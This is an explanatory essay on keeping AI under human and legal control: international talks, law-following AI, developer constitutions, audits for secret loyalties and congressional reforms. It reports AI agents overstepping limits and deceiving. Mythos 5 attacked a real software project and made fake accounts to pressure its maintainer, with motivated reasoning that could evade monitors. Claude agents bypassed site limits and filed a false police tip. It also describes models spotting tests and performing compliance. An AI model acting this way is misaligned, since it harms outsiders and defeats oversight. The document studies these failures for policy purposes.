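The two leading AI powers have also discussed human control with each other. After a summit in September 2026, the US government announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for dealing with AI incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Trump met China's leader, Xi Jinping, again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details. In its account, China said the countries should keep AI "always under human control", Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026).

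US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described a more definite agreement, that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. But Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) reported that no written statement released after the talks contained it. Bessent may have described the conversation accurately, but without a text, nobody can say which decisions the agreement covers or what counts as being involved, and a later official could remember it differently. A better precedent is from November 2024, when the White House put in writing that Biden and Xi had affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. That statement covered much less and wasn't a treaty, but it gave people a text they could quote.

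The Chinese wording also addresses only whether AI obeys people. A government could keep every AI system under human control and still use those systems to watch its critics. Agreements between rivals might reduce the danger of an automated war, but they won't make either government answer to its own courts or voters.

### Is Europe a fair test?

The EU has less to lose from restraint than the United States does. The leading models are American, so the EU's duties on the largest models fall mainly on foreign companies. Some European governments wanted weaker rules when they had their own companies to protect. France and Germany both had promising AI developers, and in November 2023 they joined Italy in arguing that makers of general-purpose models should follow codes of conduct instead of binding rules with penalties, but they mostly lost that argument.

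The omnibus is consistent with this. It kept the duties on the largest models on schedule and delayed the high-risk rules, which would have burdened many European businesses. This doesn't prove favouritism, since the delayed rules were the ones with missing standards. But it suggests that legislators will loosen a limit to help companies even when they aren't close to winning a race. A country that is behind may also be tempted to drop safeguards to catch up.

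Landmines are a harder test of European restraint, though they don't involve AI. Five EU countries that border Russia (Finland, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland) joined the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines when they felt safe, but decided in 2025 to leave it because they feared a Russian attack. They did so openly, after votes in parliament and with six months' notice. The Pentagon could loosen its directive on autonomous weapons without a legislative vote or advance notice.

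## Can AI be built to obey the law?

Treaties, statutes and court orders bind people. Another approach is to build AI that refuses to break the law, whoever gives the order. This can work only if AI systems reliably stay within the limits people set, and in 2026 several of the most capable systems did not.

### An attack nobody ordered

In late July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, put seven models through 122 runs of one exercise in which they were supposed to break into a simulated network. In 10 of the runs, agents acted against real targets on the internet, according to Shivam in *UK's AI watchdog catches Anthropic and OpenAI's agent going rogue in test*. The institute counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

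Nobody had told Mythos 5 to attack outsiders, but in the worst case it submitted malicious code to a real open-source software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer into accepting the code. A human reviewer rejected the code, and the institute says the attack did no harm. The institute had given the agents internet access and switched off their safeguards against hacking, so the exercise doesn't show how often such attacks would happen in ordinary use.

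During the attack, Mythos 5 described its targets as "personas", as if they were part of the exercise. If that was an honest mistake, better information should have corrected it. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested this by replaying the incident with a simulator in place of the internet. On long tasks, a model periodically summarises its work and continues from the summary. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack and added up to 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test.

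With about four of the 16 additions, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked, that the attack would harm a real person and was out of bounds. But it still attacked in every run, even with all 16 additions. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it attacked in 3 of 25 runs. They note that people would normally put such an instruction in the prompt, not in a summary.

Mythos 5 often gave bad reasons for treating the maintainer as simulated. For example, it cited a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, although many human programmers use such assistants. The researchers found clearly invalid arguments only in support of the conclusion that the maintainer wasn't real. They call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect that it comes from training that favours finishing tasks, but they lack the details of Anthropic's training needed to confirm this.

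Such reasoning makes a model harder to supervise, because anyone who reads it finds a plausible excuse for the model's behavior. Järviniemi and colleagues report that, for this reason, one of Anthropic's monitors would probably have missed a similar incident at the company. According to The Indian Express' *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*, Anthropic says its internal systems would have immediately flagged the attack in the institute's test.

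Mythos 5 attacked more often than any other model tested, though most of the others also did so in some runs. In 100 new simulated scenarios, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 32%, and six other models in 0% to 8%. In Anthropic's own replay of the July attack, Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of runs, compared with 0% to 13% for three other models (Kumari, in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*).

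Claude models released after Mythos 5 almost never attacked in the 100 scenarios, but they were much more likely to suspect that someone was testing them. They may have become better behaved or just better at spotting tests. GPT-6 Astra's result is also hard to interpret, because in 89% of runs it stated that its tool results were fake. GPT-5.5 never delivered an attack, but its reasoning mostly cited practical obstacles, so it might have attacked an easier target.

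### Forms, fees and a false police tip

In October, Anthropic reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by federal, state and local agencies. In most cases, Claude worked around an obstacle instead of stopping, according to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*. One model submitted a real government form when its practice copy failed to load. Mythos 5 obtained public data from a state agency without paying the fee. Anthropic considers the harm minimal.

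The best-known case involved Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model that was working through example tasks on random web pages. On July 18, it came across a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder and submitted a tip that it "may have information". It also mentioned seeing "someone matching the description", though the page had described no suspect. Claude's instructions banned logging in and sharing personal information but didn't cover submitting forms. Anthropic thinks Claude was producing example text, not trying to deceive anyone.

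The police system marked the tip as spam. Anthropic didn't discover it until September 28, 72 days later, and the police called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". The company found these cases in a review of old transcripts that it began after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, according to Engadget's *Anthropic says its AI agents tried to break into government websites*. OpenAI has confirmed that its own agents meddled with websites of the Commerce Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission. So even the government may depend on developers to notice and report what their agents have done to official systems.

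Anthropic has since cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations. Four earlier incidents, which Anthropic assessed in September, had a simpler cause. People had told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet connection, but a mistake in the test setup had given it access.

No official ordered any of these actions. The agents went beyond their instructions, usually to finish a task. That is a bad sign for a plan that relies on AI to respect legal limits that get in the way of a task.

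### Loyal, but only within the law

*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes that an AI agent should be loyal to the person it works for, but only within the law. It would refuse illegal orders and would not use illegal means to carry out legal ones. The attack on the software project would have violated the second requirement.

They contrast a law-following AI with an "AI henchman", which obeys its user and treats the law only as a source of risk. A henchman would avoid crimes that might get its user into trouble, much as a drug smuggler keeps to the speed limit. A law-following AI would obey the law regardless of the chance of getting caught.

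Human officials refuse illegal orders partly out of conscience and partly because they could be imprisoned or sued. Punishment doesn't work on an AI agent, and the law may leave its victims with no one to sue. O'Keefe and colleagues imagine a prison warden who forges a doctor's note to deny a prisoner medicine, permanently damaging the prisoner's sight. The prisoner can sue the warden, and the state will probably pay. If an AI agent ran the prison and did the same thing, the prisoner might get nothing, because the relevant civil rights law allows suits only against a "person" and the state may be immune.

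Developers would therefore have to build in the refusal beforehand. *AI Agents Must Follow the Law* (O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan 2025) proposes that Congress fund government AI agents only if agencies first show, by a specified test, that the agents follow the law. The requirement would apply above all to coercive work, such as surveillance, prosecution and prisons. It would cover a core set of laws, including the Constitution and criminal law, since requiring perfect obedience to every regulation would be impractical.

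AI agents that refuse illegal orders would replace only part of the protection that human refusal provides. Every copy of an agent could refuse, and nobody could bribe it or threaten its family. But a human who refuses can also resign or talk to a journalist. If an agent only refuses, the official who gave the order can look for another system that will comply, and nobody else will know.

### An order to spy on opponents

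Suppose a White House aide tells an AI agent at an investigative agency to find damaging material on 50 organisers from the opposing party. What the agent does depends on the exact order and on what its developers trained it to follow.

| The order | An agent that only obeys | An agent that follows the law | An agent that follows its maker's values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Break into their phones without a warrant | Does it, and covers its tracks to protect the aide | Refuses | Probably refuses |
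| Buy their location records from data brokers | Does it | Might do it | Depends on the maker |
| Search one organiser's email under a valid warrant in a bribery case | Does it | Does it | Probably does it, but might refuse because the target is a political opponent |

Buying location records is the hardest case. Agencies argue they can buy such data without a warrant, and no court ruling or statute clearly stops them. The First Amendment forbids officials to punish people for their politics, but the aide could say the purchase is for a security check. A law-following agent would have to work out the aide's real purpose. The aide could also divide the job, with one agent listing the organisers, another buying the records and a third matching them, so that no agent saw the whole plan.

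Even an agent's motive could be hard to prove. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan warn that AI henchmen at the tax agency could pick political opponents for audits without leaving any record of that decision. The opponents would then have little evidence to take to court. Law-following AI would help them only if it also kept honest records that a judge could examine.

### What the developers have written

Leading developers already give their models written rules about the law and power. Anthropic's 2023 rules for Claude, quoted by O'Keefe and colleagues, favoured the response "least associated with planning or engaging in any illegal, fraudulent, or manipulative activity". In January 2026 Anthropic published a much longer constitution, which it uses in training. Anthropic writes there that seizures of power have historically needed "many human hands", and that it wants Claude's refusal to help to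 provide a similar check. Claude is supposed to refuse even if the request comes from Anthropic.

Under Anthropic's 2026 constitution, Claude should judge whether power is legitimate by how someone gains it, whether others can still check it, and whether it is used openly. Claude's support for checks and balances doesn't have to depend on the law requiring them, so it might refuse to buy the organisers' location records even if the purchase were legal. But Anthropic says that some of its specialised models don't fully fit the constitution, so a government can't assume that every version of Claude follows it.

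OpenAI's equivalent, the Model Spec, started out closer to law-following AI. The February 2025 version required models to comply with applicable laws and said they "must not engage in illegal activity". Versions from late 2025 also rule out helping with "persecution or mass surveillance", even where a country's law allows it. Anthropic's document is more explicit about illegitimate power, including Anthropic's own. Neither document is a constitutional constraint, because each company can rewrite its rules whenever it likes.

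There is much less evidence about whether models follow these rules when the stakes are high. O'Keefe and colleagues cite OpenAI's tests of GPT-4.5, a 2025 model, which refused 85% to 99% of requests that broke the company's rules and answered 71% to 85% of those that didn't. The tests measured how a chatbot responded to requests, not what an agent did when an official with real authority gave it an order.

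The UK institute's replays are more informative because they compare models' answers with their actions. Six of the seven models compared often kept attacking in situations where, when asked, they answered that attacking would harm real people. An AI agent could therefore pass an exam in constitutional law and still carry out an illegal search.

Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, warns of "performative compliance", in which a model might learn to obey the law when someone is watching and break it when supervision weakens. The paper cites experiments by Anthropic in which agents used blackmail and deception, often despite explicit prohibitions. It proposes testing whether a model's respect for the law changes with the situation, monitoring models after release, and limiting what agents can do. Any set of rules would need these precautions, and Hernandez Delgado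 finds no technical reason to think training AI to follow the law is easier than training it to follow moral values.

### When the law is unclear or unjust

Even a perfectly reliable system would have to know what the law requires. Hernandez Delgado asks whether it should follow the letter of the law or its spirit. If it follows the letter, it may find a loophole that defeats the law's purpose. If it follows the spirit, it has to judge what the purpose is, which brings back many of the moral disagreements that following the law was supposed to avoid. Human judges face the same problem, but people can appeal a judge's decision.

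Some laws were written for people acting at human speed. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) points out that an action can be harmless when a person does it but harmful when AI does it at enormous speed or scale. Profiling people from purchased records is an example. Many crimes also depend on intent, and lawyers haven't settled how to apply that requirement to AI.

In the autumn of 2026, a law-following AI agent at the Pentagon would have faced the two conflicting rulings on Anthropic. The rulings concerned different statutes, so the agent might have been able to obey both. Deciding which court was right about the officials' motives would have been much harder.

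A president could also claim the authority to interpret the law for the whole executive branch. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan see good arguments that Congress could still require law-following AI, but they want the case to be "airtight" because the Supreme Court is sympathetic to broad claims of presidential power. *Trump v. Slaughter* has since made this concern more pressing.

If AI agents have to accept the interpretation of the law given by the president's lawyers, a secret memo could authorise almost anything, as secret memos did for warrantless wiretapping for a time after 2001. If they accept only court rulings, they will often have no answer, because most orders never reach a judge. As a compromise, agents could refuse orders that courts or clear statutes forbid and refer doubtful cases to a human lawyer. The referral would achieve little unless that lawyer had some independence from the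 official who gave the order.

The law can also be clear and wrong. In 1942, a law-following AI would probably have helped to force Japanese Americans from their homes. The president and Congress approved the removal, and the Supreme Court later upheld it. Law-following AI therefore offers weak protection against an elected leader who controls the legislature and changes the law before abandoning democracy.

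O'Keefe and colleagues don't argue that law should be the only constraint on AI besides loyalty to its user. Adding moral limits would help when laws are unjust, but someone would have to choose those limits.

### Who writes the rules?

AI companies currently choose the values their systems follow. O'Keefe and colleagues cite Google's Gemini, which in 2024 produced pictures of racially diverse German soldiers from 1943 and refused to draw a "white couple" while drawing couples of other races. Google had been trying to make its pictures more diverse. Critics took the episode as proof that developers were building their own politics into AI.

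The strongest argument for basing government AI on the law rather than a company's values is that the law has a better claim to bind everyone, since elected legislators write it and independent courts interpret it. But a company would still train the model and decide in practice how it handles doubtful cases. The company could also build in a secret loyalty that a test of ordinary lawfulness would miss.

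Congress could reduce the company's role by writing the standard itself and having someone outside both the company and the executive branch run the test. Putting the requirement in a statute would also protect suppliers. The D.C. Circuit ruled that training limits can "manipulate" a model, so a company that builds in refusals on its own initiative risks exclusion from Pentagon work.

Work on the details is still at an early stage. More than 40 scholars discussed the idea in August 2025, and the Institute for Law & AI's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026) reports their main points without trying to state a consensus.

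### Does refusal weaken human authority?

An AI system can refuse a general's illegal order and still be under human control. Soldiers already have a duty to refuse clearly illegal orders, and ordinary agency law requires agents to obey only lawful ones. An official has no authority to order a crime, so a system that refuses to commit one does not reduce the official's authority.

Wrong refusals are a more serious problem. If software on a warship misread the law and refused to fire at an incoming missile, the crew could die, and every ship with the same software might fail the same way. This is a good reason to start with domestic surveillance and prosecution, where a delay is usually less dangerous and a judge can settle the question.

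What the system does after it refuses also matters. If it only declines, people can do the job themselves, ask a court or retrain it. If it deceives officials or locks them out, it has taken control from them. Even simple refusal becomes more powerful as AI replaces staff, because an agency with no human investigators left has nobody to do the work instead.

The incidents of 2026 suggest that overreach is the more immediate danger. Mythos 5's bad arguments consistently favoured carrying on with its task. If other models share this bias, they will more often find excuses to carry out an illegal search than to refuse a legal one. This is a guess based on hacking tests, and Järviniemi and colleagues don't show that their findings apply to other kinds of work.

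### An AI guard for the constitution

Some people would give AI a larger role and rely on it to stop coups. *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and three co-authors, suggests that developers could test military AI extensively to make sure it wouldn't help with a coup. In a passage that O'Keefe and colleagues quote, it says that if the law is truly unclear in a crisis, the AI could either follow its best interpretation of the law or stand aside and leave the matter to human soldiers.

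If the AI stands aside, people decide who is president, as long as there are still enough human soldiers to make that decision. The AI would be making it for them if it followed its own best interpretation of the law.

A bolder version of the idea would make a fully automated army loyal to democracy instead of to the president. Supporters argue that this would be safer than requiring several officials to approve the army's orders, because the officials could agree to share power. They add that democracies already depend on what their soldiers believe, so the AI would take over a role that soldiers already have.

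The main objection is that this gives AI the last word on what democracy requires. Soldiers are citizens who argue with one another, change their minds and eventually retire, whereas an AI army would have whatever values its training gave it. The AI researcher Dan Hendrycks, also quoted by O'Keefe and colleagues, argues that the law is legitimate only when its interpreter is democratically appointed or open to democratic criticism. Human courts would therefore still have to be involved even if AI followed the law.

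If Americans amended their Constitution, the guard would also have to accept the new version and reject a fake one. Someone would need to be able to update the guard, and that person could use an update to seize power. If nobody could update it, any mistake in its training would be permanent.

It would also be very hard to know beforehand whether the safeguard would work, because nobody can stage a real coup as a test. The newer Claude models that behaved best in the UK institute's scenarios were also more likely to suspect they were being tested.

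## How could control over powerful AI be divided?

Nobody would have authority over an AI set up to guard the constitution. Most other proposals divide control of AI among people and institutions that can inspect or block one another. How well these proposals would restrain a determined president depends mostly on who enforces them.

### Rules for government AI

Forethought would start with rules that keep government AI from serving a party's interests and prevent any one person from commanding enough military AI to stage a coup. Major orders could pass through several officials, or need several senior officials to agree, possibly with a judge able to veto them. These checks would cause delays, which would be tolerable for an order to send robots into an American city but not for an order to shoot down a missile. A president could also argue that Congress can't make the commander in chief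 ask a judge for permission.

Developers can put similar rules into the documents they use to train models. But the political economist Andy Hall, quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *AI and Constitutions, from My Hoover Institution Colleague Andy Hall* (2026), describes Anthropic's control over Claude's constitution as "enlightened absolutism, written down", because the company writes, interprets and enforces the document and could rewrite it tomorrow.

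A supplier's contract can limit how a government uses AI, but the government can exclude a supplier that won't drop its terms. In April 2025, Forethought argued that a government can't change a supplier's terms by itself. Ten months later, the Pentagon gave Anthropic three days to drop its terms and excluded the company after it refused.

Trump made this approach general on June 5, 2026, in the White House memorandum NSPM-11. National security agencies must make sure that no company can disable or materially change an AI system that troops depend on without the government's approval. As far as the law permits, they must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies. There is good reason for these rules, since a supplier shouldn't be able to switch off a weapon in the middle of a battle, but they leave suppliers with little power to enforce their own limits.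 Agency heads can grant exceptions for up to a year and must report them to two White House advisers, but the memorandum doesn't require them to tell Congress.

In Congress, Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on July 23. It would require developers of the most powerful AI systems to be able to shut them down (Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). If the Pentagon bought such a system, NSPM-11 would let the developer shut it down only with the government's approval.

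NSPM-11 also forbids unlawful surveillance. Vinh Nguyen, formerly the National Security Agency's chief responsible AI officer, notes that the memo doesn't settle who decides what is unlawful, and he wants Congress to write the ban into law (Nguyen and Horowitz, *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right*). Senator Elissa Slotkin has introduced the AI Guardrails Act of 2026, which would ban AI-aided mass surveillance of Americans (BGR, *This New AI Bill Would Do More Than Just Ban Surveilling Americans*, 2026). Judges could enforce such a law, but only if someone discovered the surveillance and sued.

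### Audits for secret loyalties

Forethought says auditors trying to find a secret loyalty need access to a model's training data, its inner workings and ideally the code that produced it. It cites a 2025 experiment in which Marks and colleagues gave a model a hidden objective. Teams with access to the training data identified the objective, but a team that could only talk to the model did not.

Companies can also make loyalties harder to plant by putting different teams in charge of different stages of training and having several people review all the code. They can also store a digital fingerprint of the finished model to reveal later tampering. These steps slow researchers down, and opposing lawyers could demand the logs in a lawsuit. An executive could undermine an audit by limiting what the auditors see, and a president could do so by classifying a government model and choosing the auditors.

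No federal law requires such audits yet. A House discussion draft from June 2026, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, would require outside audits of the largest developers twice a year, with penalties of up to $1 million per day (Lau, Frame and Lennett (2026), in *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Mondaq's *AI* (2026) reports that Illinois has passed a bill, S.B. 315, requiring annual independent audits of frontier models. Both seem to concern general safety, so an auditor might satisfy them without looking for secret loyalties.

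Senators Jim Banks and Kirsten Gillibrand introduced a more specific bill, S. 5601, on September 29. It would require the Pentagon's largest AI suppliers to report how they protect their models from theft and tampering, according to The Vanguard USA's *Senate bill S. 5601 targets Pentagon AI supplier security* (2026). Suppliers would have 72 hours to report an acute national security risk, and the defense secretary would then have seven days to tell the armed services committees, so Congress could learn of sabotage within ten days. But if the secretary had ordered the tampering, Congress would be relying on the secretary to report it.

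### More users and more suppliers

Forethought argues that several institutions should have access to powerful AI, so that no small group has far better tools than the people watching it. How widely each capability is shared would depend on how dangerous it is. Every party in Congress could use AI that is good at political strategy, while hacking tools would go first to people who defend critical systems. Only a few government bodies would oversee AI that designs weapons.

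Congress is far from having the same access to AI as the executive branch. Senate staff may use three basic chat tools, but not agents such as OpenAI's Codex or Anthropic's Claude Code, according to NPR's *As Congress confronts AI, Senate lawmakers are shut off* (2026). The Senate has reason to be cautious, because agents could leak confidential files. Meanwhile, Trump has told national security agencies to make the most advanced models broadly available to their staff "without delay".

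Officials have gone furthest in adopting Forethought's advice to buy from several suppliers. The Vanguard USA reports that the Pentagon announced contracts with four frontier AI companies in 2025 and agreements with eight companies in May 2026, leaving out Anthropic. NSPM-11 then gave agencies 120 days to change their purchasing so they could quickly bring in models from multiple vendors.

Trump wanted to avoid depending on one company, whereas Forethought mainly worries that one company could plant a secret loyalty in every military system. Eight suppliers would offer little protection against that if they all built on the same model. More suppliers also make each one's refusal matter less, because an agency can take the job elsewhere. The policy therefore protects the government from a disloyal company better than it protects the public from a lawless president.

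### What Congress and the courts could add

Rozenshtein, who is more confident about the dangers than the solutions, suggests several reforms. Most would need a law, which a president could veto.

Congress could require its approval before the executive branch uses any highly capable AI system. At present, Congress usually needs a veto-proof majority to stop a system the president wants. Under this reform, either chamber could stop it by doing nothing. The delay could be a serious problem, because companies release new models every few months and agencies would be stuck with old ones while they waited for a vote. Congress could reduce the delay by approving a type of use instead of each model, and it could keep some details in a classified annex. A president might avoid a vote by calling a new system an upgrade of an approved one.

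Presidents can now renew emergency declarations every year on their own. Declarations could instead expire after 30 or 60 days unless Congress renewed them. A president could still respond to an attack at once but would need Congress's approval to keep the emergency powers longer. The law would also have to stop a president from declaring nearly the same emergency again once the first declaration expired.

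An independent inspector general for AI, with technical experts and security clearance, could examine secret systems and report to Congress. This would cause little delay and give only a few more people access to secret information. But inspectors general can't usually halt a programme, and a president can try to fire them. In January 2025, Trump fired about 17 of them without giving Congress the 30 days' notice the law required.

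The House intelligence committee has approved more modest changes in its intelligence bill for fiscal 2027. The bill would give the intelligence agencies' existing inspector general more power to investigate fraud and waste, and would ban agencies from hiding financial information from the intelligence committees, according to ExecutiveGov's *House FY2027 Intelligence Authorization Act Focuses on AI, Oversight and OSINT* (2026). Members of Congress can discover a secret programme through its budget, as some did during the Manhattan Project.

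Rozenshtein would also revive the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised lawmakers until Congress defunded it in 1995, and give judges training and access to technical experts. These may be the easiest reforms to adopt, because they take no power away from the president. But lawmakers and judges who understand an AI system may still defer to the president about it.

Some Democrats want a committee devoted to AI, much like the one that oversaw atomic energy. Lau and colleagues report that Hakeem Jeffries, who is due to become House speaker in January, hadn't ruled out a select panel as of October. Some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against it to protect their own jurisdictions.

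### Sharing power outside Washington

*The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) proposes a broader division of control. It treats some AI systems as a fourth actor in society, alongside people, the state and companies, because these systems now make decisions that institutions used to make. It doesn't claim that AI is a person.

One plan borrows from James Madison, who wanted local and central powers to limit each other. Communities could veto the use of an AI system in their area, and an AI's authority to make decisions would expire unless someone renewed it. A central oversight body could subpoena records and punish violations. The law could also bar AI from some decisions, such as those on criminal sentences and asylum claims.

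A city could enforce its veto against its own police, though this would cause some delay. It could not enforce the veto against the FBI, because federal law overrides city law. Expiry dates would work better against a president, as the end of bulk phone records collection showed. If AI is treated as an actor, officials might blame the system for their own decisions. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues leave open who should be liable when AI causes harm.

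Another option is an industry body. On July 14, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed one modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which Wall Street firms fund to regulate themselves. Companies would submit models for testing, and models would eventually have to pass before release in the US. Three days later, Bloomberg reported that the administration was considering a similar regulator, according to Lau and colleagues.

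Stanger prefers this to improvised decisions but doubts that companies can oversee themselves. Facebook put more than $200 million into an independent board to review its content decisions, yet Mark Zuckerberg rewrote the platform's speech rules in January 2025 without consulting it. Stanger proposes that public libraries and other civic groups run their own AI systems, starting with 100 to 150 institutions for $1 billion to $1.5 billion over three years. These systems would give people an alternative to the big companies, but couldn't stop an agency from misusing AI.

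### One project or several companies?

In 2024, a congressional commission on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" for advanced AI (War on the Rocks, *The Manhattan Project Mindset*). In March 2026, Sam Altman said it might be better if the government built artificial general intelligence, though he thought this unlikely on the current path (Futurism, *Insiders Afraid the Government Will Nationalize the AI Industry*).

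One argument for a single project is that voters can remove a president but not a chief executive. A single project would also stop American companies from racing one another. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, fewer teams meant a lower chance of disaster. Pooling the companies' computers might lengthen the lead over China and leave more time for safety work.

A single project might also be harder to steal from. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) cites a finding by the research organisation RAND that companies may be unable to protect their models from well-resourced states without government help. Suppose, hypothetically, that three companies each have an independent 10% chance per year of having their best model stolen. The chance of at least one theft in a year is 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%. A single project would be safer even if its greater value to thieves doubled its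 risk to 20%.

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) tentatively concludes that centralising Western AGI development would do more harm than good. China might respond to a single American project by merging its own projects and trying harder to steal from the American one. The US government can also help several companies protect their models without merging them, and NSPM-11 orders agencies to offer this help.

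The stronger argument for having several companies is that they can check one another's power. Rivals have the expertise and the motive to expose a model that is dangerous or has secret loyalties. With only one project, its own staff might be the only people able to judge its work. Its leaders or the president could misuse the project, and Congress and the courts would have to stop them without a competitor's help.

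Designers could build checks into a single project, for example by letting several companies adapt and sell its models. Forethought worries that the project's leaders could later reverse such policies, whereas companies have to compete to survive. Its coup report suggests that the legislature could approve the hiring and firing of top officials. The Senate can confirm them, but since 1926 the Supreme Court has held that Congress can't require the president to get its consent before firing executive officials.

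Dividing control among several companies protects less well against a president, who can pressure each one separately, as Howard Lutnick's letter to Anthropic showed. Still, a president would have to win over or coerce more people than if the companies merged, and any of the companies could sue. Government help with security would provide much of the protection against theft expected from a merger, but nobody has found a good substitute for a rival that can check the leader's work.

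A third possibility is a project run by several democracies. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) argues that this would raise fewer concerns about legitimacy than a national project. Allies could object to misuse, but involving them would slow decisions and require sharing secrets. The United States and Britain set a precedent in 1943, when each promised not to use an atomic bomb against anyone else without the other's consent. Britain consented in July 1945 and had given up its veto by 1948.

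### Following one surveillance order

Suppose a president declares an emergency over foreign-backed unrest and secretly orders an intelligence agency to build an AI system that identifies protest organisers. The agency will buy location and spending records on millions of Americans for the system to use.

| Who | Under present law | With the reforms |
|---|---|---|
| Agency staff | Learn first; can object, resign or leak | Can also go to a cleared AI inspector general |
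| AI supplier | May learn from the contract; can refuse unlawful work, but the agency has other suppliers | Outside auditors can check what the system does |
| Congress | Intelligence committees should learn of it, perhaps late; can ask questions and cut later funding | Must approve it first, with technical staff to explain it |
| Courts | Learn of it only if someone sues; can then stop it | Have independent experts, and perhaps the inspector general's findings |
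| States | Can withhold their own records | No change |
| The public | Probably learns from a leak | Might learn from the debate in Congress, unless it is secret |

Under current law, the agency could probably start before anyone outside the executive branch could object. The president must keep the intelligence committees "fully and currently informed", but they can't cancel the order. A court isn't likely to see the order beforehand either, because agencies argue that they don't need a warrant to buy data. In June 2026, the Supreme Court ruled 6 to 3 in *Chatrie v. United States* that police carried out a search when they made Google hand over location data for phones near a crime scene, Lau and colleagues report. That would help someone challenging the system, though the case wasn't about data the government buys.

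Under the reforms, the president would need both chambers' approval before the agency could switch on the system. If the agency went ahead anyway, the inspector general could alert Congress within days. The limit on emergencies would help less, because the agency doesn't need an emergency to buy data.

A determined president could still describe the system as an upgrade, assign it to an immigration agency that might not have to inform the intelligence committees, or fire the inspector general. Congress could respond by banning any spending on AI systems it hasn't approved. Officials who knowingly break such a ban can go to prison, but the Justice Department, which answers to the president, decides whether to charge them. The supplier might be harder to persuade than the officials, since it could do the work and never get paid.
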